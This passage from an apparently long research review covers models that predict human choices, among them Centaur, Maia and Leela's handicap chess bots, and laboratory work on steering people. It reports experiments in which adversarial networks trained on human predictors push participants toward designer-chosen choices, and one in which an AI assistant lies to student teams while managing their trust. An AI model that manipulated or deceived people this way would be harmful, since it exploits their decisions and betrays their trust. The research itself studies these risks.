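Psychologists have argued about the same problem on a much larger scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers took Llama, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment in words, including the instructions and the person's earlier choices, and trained the model to predict only the choices. Like Maia, Centaur is trained to imitate people, but it covers gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks instead of one game.

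Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialized models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 0.64, and the specialized models about 0.57.

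Stronger evidence comes from experiments that Centaur wasn't trained on. After training on a task in which people travel by spaceship to look for treasure, it predicted behavior well in a version with magic carpets. It also predicted behavior well when a gambling task offered three options instead of two, and it predicted people's behavior in logical reasoning experiments better than Llama did, although its training data included no experiments of that kind. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped predict how long people took to make it, and its internal activity predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did.

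Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate whole series of choices by feeding its own answers back to it. In one gambling task, its average score was close to people's, and it explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. This test is harder than predicting each choice from a real person's earlier choices, because small errors can build up. Musslick (2025) argues that a reliable simulator of human participants could transform behavioral science much as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed chemistry.

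In the title of their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues called their system "a foundation model of human cognition." Critics doubted that accurate predictions justify this description.

Some critics test these models by changing the experiments in ways that should strongly affect people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) reports that when he gave Centaur longer lists of digits to remember, it sometimes repeated 256 without a mistake, while people usually manage about seven. It could also answer accurately when told to respond within a thousandth of a second, which no person can do. Its good predictions for ordinary lists therefore don't come from anything like a person's limited memory.

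Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text Centaur received in four tasks where it had done especially well. In one test they removed the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to always answer "J". In both, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialized models in all four tasks. When they removed both the instructions and the descriptions of what happened, leaving only the sequence of choices, it still did better in two of the tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies partly on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat the previous choice.

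Some of these results are more damaging than others. Without the instructions, Centaur's input still showed which choices earned points, and a psychologist might also work out the task from that. People do repeat earlier choices, so a good predictor should use that pattern. Centaur failed more clearly when instructed to answer "J", because a person given that instruction would press J, while Centaur kept predicting the behavior of people given different instructions. Still, its accuracy fell in every condition, so it had been making some use of the removed text.

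The more basic objection is that even accurate predictions of behavior don't explain it. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this argument and also objects that Centaur hasn't been tested severely enough. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. For instance, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer a person leaves them alone. But the method behind Centaur could learn to predict imaginary people with such memories if someone supplied the data. The paper concludes that Centaur leads toward a model of behavior without cognition.

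Centaur's training method would work on an artificial agent's choices as well as on people's. This is compatible with a result from Binz and colleagues, who reported that in a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. Centaur is better at predicting people because it was trained on them. Maia's training method would also work on players that aren't human. Both systems are human-like because of their data, whereas the four-in-a-row model would fit some kinds of player badly whatever data it received.

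The published replies don't fully settle the matter. Binz and colleagues cited an old proposal to have rival models compete across ten experiments to overcome resistance to unified models of the mind, and noted that Centaur had won the equivalent of 16 such contests. But most critics accept that Centaur predicts well. Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a detailed response to the later criticism. Their conclusion is more cautious than the preprint's title, since it leaves turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

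They also gave an example of how that might work. People had to choose between two products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. Another language model generated the explanation that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur still predicted the choices much better than this rule did. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur got right and noticed that people sometimes picked a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A formula that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

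Kuperwajs and colleagues did essentially this with four-in-a-row. In both cases the predictor showed where an explanation was failing, and people supplied a better one. Orr and colleagues are probably right that a predictor of this kind isn't a theory of the mind, but it may still lead researchers to one.

### Tests that a chess predictor would have to pass

These disputes suggest that better evidence about Maia would include transfer to a new task. Researchers could fit a network to a person's games and then test whether it predicts which side the person thinks is winning, or which of two moves the person would recommend to a friend. The four-in-a-row model narrowly passed tests like these. Maia does well in positions it has never seen, but it is still predicting the next move in a game. Maia-3 also forecasts the result of each game, but its developers trained it to do that on recorded results,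 so that isn't transfer either.

Researchers could also change the conditions and check whether the predictor's errors change as people's do. Karvonen's games with 20 random moves come close to such a test, and the network seems to fail it. A strong player who takes over a strange position doesn't start playing like a beginner, but the network appears to have played as if it were imitating one. This makes sense for a predictor, because bad moves in its training games came from bad players. Karvonen didn't have people play from the same positions, so it is unclear how much they would have struggled. Maia-3 might do better because it receives the players' ratings directly.

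Time pressure would be another useful test. In the four-in-a-row model, an experimenter can reduce the search and compare the resulting errors with those of people in a hurry. Maia has no adjustable part that represents thinking time. A network given the clock time as an input could learn from fast games how often people blunder in them, but that would still be ordinary prediction. Predicting the effect of a time limit that the training games didn't include would be a harder test.

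The most direct evidence would be a match between the network's internal steps and a player's. Researchers have found look-ahead inside the chess network Leela, but Leela learned from self-play, not from human games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) builds on earlier work showing that Leela's network represents future moves even without a tree search. Disturbing the network's activity on the squares where those later moves would land makes it less likely to choose the right first move.

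A network can develop look-ahead without any human games, so finding it doesn't show that the network models humans. A more informative test for Maia would be whether its look-ahead changes with the player's rating. Maia-3 might internally follow a combination for one move when given a rating of 1100 and for three moves when given 1900. If real players of those ratings differed in the same way, that would be good evidence that Maia-3 represents part of how they think. The published work on Maia doesn't seem to include this experiment.

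Finding look-ahead in Maia would not be enough to show that look-ahead produces its predictions. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles that Leela's network solves partway through its calculations but gets wrong in its final answer. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quieter moves. Its look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but a learned bias toward safe play overrode it. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from that bias, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

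No published test has shown that a chess move predictor represents how people choose their moves. This counts against calling it a model of human thinking, but its predictions are just as useful to an opponent. A program can exploit a likely mistake without representing why people make it. In four-in-a-row, the network that doesn't explain how people choose their moves predicted those moves better than the model that does.

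## Leela's handicap bots: beating people by learning their mistakes

A group of chess bots on Lichess win games by exploiting mistakes that humans are likely to make. The bots are versions of Leela that start with pieces missing, a handicap that chess players call odds. At knight odds Leela starts without one of its knights, and at queen odds it starts without its queen. With either handicap, the bots would lose to perfect play, but they beat many strong players. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, grandmaster Larry Kaufman counts just over a million games by December 6, 2025, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. He adjusts the bots' settings and runs them on computers at home, while other volunteers train the networks.

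### Why an ordinary engine plays badly at odds

An ordinary engine evaluates each move by assuming the best reply, so when it starts a queen down, it rates every move as losing. Those ratings give it little basis for choosing a move that a person would find hard to answer.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested a version of Leela playing at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Leela won 23% of its games when it examined 100 positions before each move, 35% when it examined 800, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. A longer search finds more of the replies that would refute Leela's tricks, so Leela stops playing those tricks even though a weaker opponent would often miss the replies.

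Suppose Leela is a knight down and has a choice between two moves. The safe move wins 10% of the time. The other move sets a trap, which wins 2% of the time if the opponent finds the one refutation and 60% of the time otherwise. If p is the chance that the opponent finds it, then

chance of winning with the trap = 0.02p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 − 0.58p

The trap wins more often than the safe move whenever p, the probability that the opponent finds the refutation, is below 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. An engine that assumes perfect replies sets p to 1, so it gives the trap a 2% chance of winning, compared with 10% for the safe move, and plays the safe move. A predictor of human moves can supply a better estimate of p. If that estimate is 70%, the trap wins 19.4% of the time, almost twice as often as the safe move.

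The handicap makes traps more worthwhile because Leela's chance of winning is already low, so a failed trap reduces it only slightly. In an even game, by contrast, the safe move might win 50% of the time, and a trap might win 10% of the time if the opponent refutes it and 90% otherwise. That trap is worth setting only if p, the probability that the opponent refutes it, is below 50%.

The forecast also has to be fairly accurate. If the predictor puts p at 80% when 90% of players find the refutation, Leela will calculate that the trap wins 13.6% of the time, but it will win only 7.8%.

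### Contempt: a rating gap and no human games

The first bots relied on a setting called contempt, which Lc0, the volunteer project behind Leela, added in 2023. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. Contempt adjusts these chances, and needs only an estimate of how much stronger Leela is than its opponent. By early 2024, Lc0 was using a rating of 3300 for Leela and a gap of 450 points at knight odds, which implies an opponent rated 2850.

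The adjustment can change which move looks best. Suppose that against an equal opponent, Leela would score 6% after trading queens and 5% after keeping them on the board. Against a much weaker opponent, it might score 8% after the trade and 25% without it, because a complicated position gives the weaker player more chances to go wrong. Leela would then avoid the trade.

Contempt doesn't predict which mistakes the opponent will make. It leaves the network's move probabilities unchanged and doesn't weaken the search, so the simulated opponent still finds combinations that a real player of that rating would miss. Contempt therefore can't provide the value of p in the trap calculation.

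Even so, contempt alone produced a strong opponent. Lc0 (2023) released the first bot, LeelaKnightOdds, mainly for players rated above 2400. In its first three months it played about 180 bullet games, with one minute per player plus one second per move, against opponents with an average rating of 2560. It won 178 and drew 2. It was weaker in slower games, performing at about 2700 on the international chess federation's scale in blitz (three to five minutes per player) and about 2630 in longer games.

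Very strong players could still beat it. In March 2024, the Czech grandmaster David Navara won a match 7–3 against a version that used contempt (Sadler, 2024, *GM David Navara*).

Contempt also worked less well with larger handicaps. According to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the quality of play fell quickly as Leela started with fewer pieces. The network had learned from ordinary games, and when it started without bishops, it seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there.

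### Training against imitations of people

In 2024 the volunteers began fine-tuning Leela's network on handicap games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, says that in the training games the older version of Leela, which used contempt, played against an engine that emulated strong human play. According to a comment under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the opponents were Maia networks, and Leela doesn't consult Maia during play.

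Kaufman confirms that the team used Maia. It started with networks called Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and later made its own human-like networks. It generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each new handicap network. Kaufman estimates that training from scratch would have taken millions of games, but the team could start from a strong Leela network.

Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, explains in the same discussion that the handicapped side always plays one color and the imitation of a person always plays the other. The network therefore learns handicap play for one color and human play for the other. When Leela searches ahead, the network's probabilities on the opponent's turns favor the moves a person would be likely to choose.

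The forum comment is therefore accurate but incomplete. The finished bot doesn't run Maia, but its own network has learned to do some of what Maia does.

Training against human-like bots seems to carry over to games against people. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) reports little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and to a human-like bot of the same strength. The team also uses these bots to decide which new networks and settings to release.

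Kaufman considers the fine-tuned networks much stronger than Leela with contempt alone, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning human mistakes. Training also gave the networks practice playing without a knight or a queen, which would help against any opponent. To separate the two effects, the team could train another network against a weakened engine as strong as the human-like one, then compare how the two networks do against people. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

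Much of the skill may be useful against any opponent, not just humans. One player in the discussion of Nakamura's matches suggested that Leela's tricky style probably wouldn't work well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, saying that the bots are also better than ordinary engines at giving odds to traditional programs, though probably by a smaller margin. Avoiding equal trades, for instance, makes sense against anyone, because having 8 points of material against 9 is better than having 4 against 5.

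### Search-contempt: keeping the imagined opponent weak

Even a network that predicts human moves can lose that advantage in a long search. Leela explores a tree of possible moves, adding one position at a time. At each turn in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the program calculates the average result from the opponent's side. At first P has a large influence, so the search mainly tries the moves the network rates as likely. As visits accumulate, the average result matters more, and the search spends most of its time on the opponent's best reply, as if a fallible person would play like a strong engine.

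Joshi's method, search-contempt, changes only how Leela searches the opponent's moves. Once the search has visited a position where the opponent is to move a fixed number of times, it freezes the share of visits each reply has received. It then chooses replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be.

In the trap example, suppose the search visits the position after the trap 40 times, trying the refutation 12 times and losing replies 28 times. If it freezes those shares, 30% of later visits will go to the refutation, and the trap's estimated chance of winning will approach 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 60% = 42.6%. An ordinary search would keep shifting visits toward the refutation, so the estimate would fall toward 2%.

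With search-contempt, Leela won more often when it searched more. In Joshi's queen-odds test, it won 37% of its games when it searched 100 positions per move, 58% with 800 and 82% with 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online, enough to raise an expected score of 50% to 70%.

Search-contempt needs no information about people. Joshi argues that it should help against any opponent that makes mistakes, including another engine. In one ordinary game that Leela played against itself, the search froze the opponent's replies after five visits. It chose a pawn move instead of the sound rook move that a standard search preferred. The network's first evaluation rated the resulting position as level, but it was close to lost for the side that had moved the pawn.

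That example also shows the drawback. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman (2025) says the queen-odds bot froze the opponent's replies after 40 visits, a limit meant to represent a fair opponent at that handicap. Kaufman thought this probably explained the bot's occasional one-move blunders. Mcgowan describes a later version that splits its effort between an ordinary search, which catches most of these blunders, and one that keeps sampling human-like replies.

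### Results against strong players

Marcogio9 reports the match against the American grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman reports two lopsided matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (December 2025) compares blitz games against elite grandmasters with slow games against weaker players. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a prize contest in which Leela played without its queen and the human played without a knight.

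| Handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 22–9 |
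| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 14–20 |

In an unofficial match against Lenderman, Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, the result expected of a player rated about 280 points higher. Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The contrast suggests that the new methods helped a great deal, although the opponents were different.

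The Jerusalem event is better evidence than most because the players competed for prize money and organizers were present to prevent cheating. Leela won 18 of the rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5. It played at blitz speed on one or two home computers, while its opponents had 90 minutes.

Leela's results in Jerusalem correspond to a rating of 2321. Its blitz results against elite grandmasters, 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, correspond to 2909. Kaufman attributes the difference of almost 600 points to the lower quality of human play in blitz. Part of it may instead come from the strength of the opponents, who had an average rating of 2714 in the blitz games and only 2166 in Jerusalem. Within the Jerusalem event, Leela's performance rating was also higher against the stronger players. Kaufman explains that Leela is configured as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so when it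 is still far behind it often allows an early draw, which weaker players accept while stronger ones play on.

Obvious blunders rarely decided the games Leela won in Jerusalem. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent, often short of time, overlooked something, and then won as the opponent made further small errors. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's evaluation of the moves. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

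The 2026 contest offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. With three minutes per player and no added time, Leela scored more than 86% against strong players in the first 300 games. The organizers then allowed one extra second per move. Players played more than 400 games at that speed before Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize. The next-best player at that speed, Felix Xie, lost 25–32. A second contest, in which Leela gives up both knights, began in March 2026 and offered a prize to the first player to win at least ten games and finish ahead overall.

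Whittington (2026) objects in *Queen for Knight challenge* that blitz and bullet games prove little because people make many careless errors at those speeds. Kaufman replies that titled players rarely agree to long games for a small prize, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He expects the bots to perform several hundred rating points lower when people have plenty of time. This is a serious limitation, but the Jerusalem results show that the bots can also beat good players in slow games.

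### Selection effects and ways to win

Online records probably make the bots look stronger than they are. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players stop or choose a smaller handicap soon after they start winning, while those who keep losing are curious enough to continue. Leela moves quickly, and people may copy its pace and play worse than they do against other people. A commenter adds that people may resign sooner, because the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch. By the post's rough estimate, these effects inflate the bots' apparent ratings by a couple of hundred points.

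A few persistent players can also distort the data. In *Update on "LeelaKnightOdds"*, Kaufman describes a player with a rating of 2008 who lost 110 games in a row at knight odds. At one of the largest handicaps, a single user played more than a thousand games and produced a spike in the results for their whole rating group.

Some players learned to exploit the bots in return. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the risk with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses each option a third of the time can't be exploited but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices and plays scissors. In chess, Leela might retreat a knight to avoid a trade, even though this worsens its position. A strong engine would probably punish the retreat, but people often don't.

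*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how the Lichess player ArnieChipmunk won by choosing sharp openings. At knight odds, Leela still follows some standard openings, including ones in which the missing knight matters immediately. After several failures, ArnieChipmunk reached a line from the 19th-century champion Paul Morphy that includes an early rook sacrifice, and won a long endgame.

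Other players tried only to draw. Pablo Restrepo, rated about 2080 on Lichess, blocked the position with pawns and moved the king back and forth while Leela tried to break through. Restrepo drew five games and lost nine this way at rook odds. Xiong, who won the 2026 prize, credited earlier practice against the queen-odds bot. The network doesn't learn from one game to the next, so a person who finds a weakness can exploit it again.

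### Would an inspector find a human model?

The finished bot consists of a network and a search program. It doesn't include Maia or any other separate component that predicts people. If Mcgowan is right, though, the network itself predicts human moves for one color. A simple test would be to take positions from people's games against the bots and measure how well the network predicts the human moves before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could then repeat the test with the handicapped side's moves in games between people. If fine-tuning improved the predictions only in the first test, that would be good evidence that the network had learned a model of its human opponents.

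That test could still miss part of what the network has learned, because training also changed which moves it favors for Leela. The network might choose an awkward knight retreat because such moves led to wins against the human-like opponents, without predicting any particular mistake. Leela might therefore keep making moves that people handle badly even if someone removed the network's forecasts of human replies. Exploitation learned through trial and error like this leaves no separate list of human errors for an inspector to find.

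Restricting the training data, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, would not necessarily help either. The handicap networks learned from games between two programs, so a simple check of their training data would find no human data. They learned about human mistakes from the opponent, which had been trained on human games. A useful rule would have to cover the data used to train a system's opponents, evaluators and simulators, as well as the data used to train the system itself.

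Under a complete ban on human data, a bot could still use contempt, which requires only a rating gap, and search-contempt, which requires only a limit on the imagined opponent's search. LeelaKnightOdds won almost all its bullet games with contempt alone. Excluding human models would therefore make exploitation in chess less effective but wouldn't prevent it, because a much stronger player can exploit errors without predicting them.

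The bots also support part of Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that human modeling is close to manipulation in design space. Volunteers used Maia to build a program that beats people, training each network on no more than about 500,000 games. The step from predicting people's moves to beating them was short, but the volunteers had to choose winning as the aim and supply a search program and a strong chess network. The program exploits people's mistakes within the rules of a game they chose to play, which is very different from deceiving them about anything outside chess.

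The skill may be narrow even within chess. Kaufman reports that a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even at queen odds when Leela had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. The network had trained only as White, but that explains at most part of the difference, since the Leela project estimates that having White is worth about 100 points in handicap games. Some of the training transfers between handicaps. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that a network trained to play without a rook was about 100 points stronger than the earlier queen-odds network when other combinations of pieces were missing.

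There is no evidence of transfer beyond chess. The network handles only chess positions, so it can't apply what it has learned about people to a conversation or even to another board game.

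## Laboratory experiments that steer people's choices

People who play Leela's handicap bots know their opponent is built to win. In several laboratory experiments, people instead did a simple task for a few cents while a program they couldn't see pushed them toward a choice its designers had picked in advance. Some of these programs used predictors far smaller than Maia, so those experiments test whether a narrow predictor is enough to influence someone who isn't playing against it.

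### Training an adversary on a predictor

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built their programs in two stages. First, they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict a person's next action. The training data came from people doing the task under ordinary conditions. At each step, the network receives the person's last action, the reward it earned and what the person now sees on the screen. It combines these with its memory to give each possible action a probability. The training loss is the same as Maia's. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had earlier used such networks to study the choices of healthy volunteers and people with depression or bipolar disorder.

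In the second stage, another network, the adversary, learns by trial and error which rewards or images to give a person. This takes far more trials than volunteers could provide (the researchers tried up to 900,000 training steps for the first task), so the adversary trains against the predictor, which stands in for a person and stays fixed. The adversary's score goes up whenever the predictor picks the action the designers want.

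The researchers then used the trained adversary with real people, who made the choices in place of the predictor. The predictor updated its memory based on what each person did, and the adversary used that memory to set the next reward or image.

### Hiding rewards on one side

In the first task, a person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face means the choice earned one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square holds a reward and can't change this afterwards. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the whole task. Its goal is to make people prefer one side, the target.

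Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they treated the sides equally.

The adversary succeeds because people never find out whether the square they didn't choose held a reward. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of choosing the target on half of the 100 trials and a 50% chance on the rest. That makes about 70 choices of the target and 30 of the other square. If the adversary places all its rewards in the trials with a 90% chance, the person finds on average 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards, but only 2.5 of the other square's 25. The target then seems to give a reward 32% of the time and the other square 8%. If the person's chance of choosing the target never changed,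 both squares would seem to give rewards equally often, however the adversary timed them. The adversary therefore needs to forecast when the person is likely to choose the target.

In simulations, the adversary often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person kept choosing the target, the adversary used up rewards on the other side and rewarded the target only occasionally. If the person strayed, it briefly increased rewards on the target. One simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other side and getting no reward. The adversary placed a reward on the other side right after each such attempt, when the person was unlikely to choose that side again.

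Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of what each option pays and updates only the option it has just chosen:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and the learner usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The adversary trained on Q-learners made them choose the target 73% of the time, but it made the predictor of human choices do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on that predictor made Q-learners choose the target only 55% of the time. Each adversary had learned to exploit a particular way of choosing. The researchers ran these crossed tests only in simulation, but the results resemble those from Maia's separate networks, which best predict the players they learned from.

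The human-trained adversary reached 76.4% against its own predictor, about 6 points more than against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that an adversary can push a predictor into situations its training data didn't cover, where it forecasts poorly. An optimizer makes this problem worse because it selects whatever works on the predictor, including strategies that exploit quirks people don't share.

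### More errors and misplaced trust

The second task tests attention. On each of 350 trials, a person sees one of two shapes. They must press the space bar for the common shape and hold back for the rare one, which appears 10% of the time. The adversary controls only the order of the shapes. It receives no information about the person's responses, so it can't adapt to them.

The researchers trained the predictor on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 more. People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary placed the rare shapes, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came at random. People became more likely to make errors as the task went on, and the adversary placed more of the rare shapes toward the end. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. The 23% increase is modest and applies only to fairly careful participants, since the analysis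 left out anyone who made 32 or more errors.

The third task is a 10-round game of trust. In each round, the person receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can invest any part of them. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to a trustee, played by the adversary, which returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it receives. People invest more after a generous repayment. If the person invests 10 units in the first round, and the trustee keeps all 30 and never receives another investment, it ends with 30 units. If it instead returns half each time and the person keeps investing 10 units, it ends with 150.

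Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 232 people who had played with a trustee that made random repayments. They then used the same predictor to train two adversaries with different goals, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal. The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap in earnings than either of the others.

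The trust game's rules allow a player to keep an investor's money, much as the rules of chess allow a trap. The task with two squares is closer to manipulation, because people are trying to learn which square gives better rewards, and the adversary times the rewards so that their own experience misleads them.

### What the predictors knew

These predictors were tiny. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists a memory of ten cells for choices between squares, eight for the attention task and three for the trust game. Each cell holds one number, so the trust predictor used three numbers to summarize everything an investor had done. The largest of these networks would have a few hundred adjustable numbers, compared with 79 million in Maia-3.

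The predictors received only recent actions, rewards and images on the screen, with no language or information about anyone's beliefs, identity or reasons. Nothing in their data distinguished a person from any other source of button presses. A whitelist that approved human models below a certain size would approve all of them. For this kind of influence, whether the predictor forecasts what the adversary controls matters more than how much information it has about people.

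### Mathematical models against intuition

The task with two squares came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had announced the year before. "Choice architecture" is the practice of influencing decisions with psychological rules of thumb, such as the idea that first impressions carry more weight. The paper proposed "choice engineering," which uses a mathematical model to calculate how best to influence them. Entrants had to place 25 rewards on each side over 100 choices, and the schedule that drew people most strongly to the target side would win. Some entrants fixed the schedule in advance, while others wrote programs that responded to each person's choices.

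There are about 6 × 10^46 possible fixed schedules, so an engineer needs a model to search them. In simulations with a Q-learner, Dan and Loewenstein compared schedules calculated from models with a simple intuitive schedule, which put the target's rewards first and the other side's last. The Q-learner chose the target 55% of the time under the intuitive schedule, 64% under a schedule calculated for Q-learning, and 70% under a program that adapted to its choices. Schedules calculated for CATIE, a different model of choice, did worse than the intuitive one, with 53% for the fixed version and 52% for the adaptive version.

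Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the CATIE schedule did best with real people, significantly outperforming schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. CATIE combines averages of past outcomes with trends, a tendency to repeat choices and some exploration. Its success suggests that these habits matter when people choose between the squares, and that Q-learning leaves some of them out.

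This result seems to apply only to fixed schedules, because an intuitive program won when the competition included adaptive entries. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this program, RaCaS. The competition tested 3,521 people, and the 262 tested with RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time.

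RaCaS gives people a pattern to discover. The team recalls in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from watching colleagues try out earlier schedules and keep remarking that they had figured out the logic. At first every second choice of the target earns a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth, before rewards become more frequent again. If the person tries the other side, the pattern pauses until they return to the target. The program places the other side's rewards on trials when the target also has a reward, or saves them for the end.

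| Method | Adapts to the person | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best intuitive fixed schedule by the RaCaS team | No | About 64% |
| Best fixed schedule, apparently the one built on CATIE | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS, built on intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Adversary trained on a neural predictor (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Yes | 70% |

The second figure is an estimate based on the differences Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between RaCaS and the best fixed schedule. The last row comes from outside the competition, with other participants, so the tiny gap between it and RaCaS is not meaningful. Among fixed schedules, the one based on the mathematical model scored perhaps a point higher than the one based on the RaCaS team's intuition, a difference that *Behind RaCaS* describes as not significant. Responding to each person's choices seems to have helped more than replacing intuition with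 a model.

RaCaS uses a few rules that its designers based on their belief that people like to follow a pattern. It has no trained predictor and doesn't forecast anyone's next choice, yet it steered people about as well as the adversary that had one. As with Leela's contempt setting, a program can profit from human choices without containing a predictor of them.

Nobody knows exactly why RaCaS works. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy predicting rewards, enjoy feeling in control, or want to avoid uncertainty, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

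### Later experiments with groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiments directly, but newer work has applied the same combination of predictor and optimizer to groups. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing and discussing everyone's answers, each student divided points among the three students and the assistant. The team scored the points given to those who had answered correctly.

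For the first ten questions, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it could lie to lower the team's score. It lied by backing the student who had been most accurate so far when that student was wrong. Each exposed lie reduced trust in the assistant, so it needed to predict how the students would divide their points after each right or wrong answer.

Musaffar and colleagues tried two ways of making this forecast. One came from psychology and treats trust as depending on a count of successes and failures. Before an adjustment that makes each student's shares add up to 1, its average is

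trust = (1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × successes + b × failures)

where a and b set how strongly each kind of outcome counts. With a = b = 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 9/12, or 0.75, and one exposed lie lowers this to 9/13, or 0.69. If failures count three times as much, the same lie lowers trust from 0.56 to 0.47. The second method was a small neural network that used the round number, who had been right, and accuracy over the last five rounds.

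The network predicted the students' decisions better. This fits the four-in-a-row research, in which a network that did not explain people's choices predicted them better than a process model. Both versions of the assistant harmed the teams, and the one that used the network posed the greater risk. But the two assistants also had somewhat different objectives and planned different distances ahead, and with only 25 teams the comparison is weak. Neither assistant used what the students said in their discussions.

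*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the method to help people. Four players depend on a shared pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a manager gives them units from the pool, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. The returned amount grows by 40%. The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, then trained a manager on these imitations to maximize the total the players keep.

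With new human players, the trained manager produced about 150% more than the best of three simple rules. That rule gave units in proportion to what each player had last returned. The manager also divided the earnings more equally. When players returned nothing, it typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that drew them back in. In an earlier experiment, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) trained a program to recommend which group members should be connected. Cooperation reached 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed connections.

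Koster and colleagues then looked for a simple rule that would do what their manager did. Their rule mixes equal shares with shares proportional to what each player last returned:

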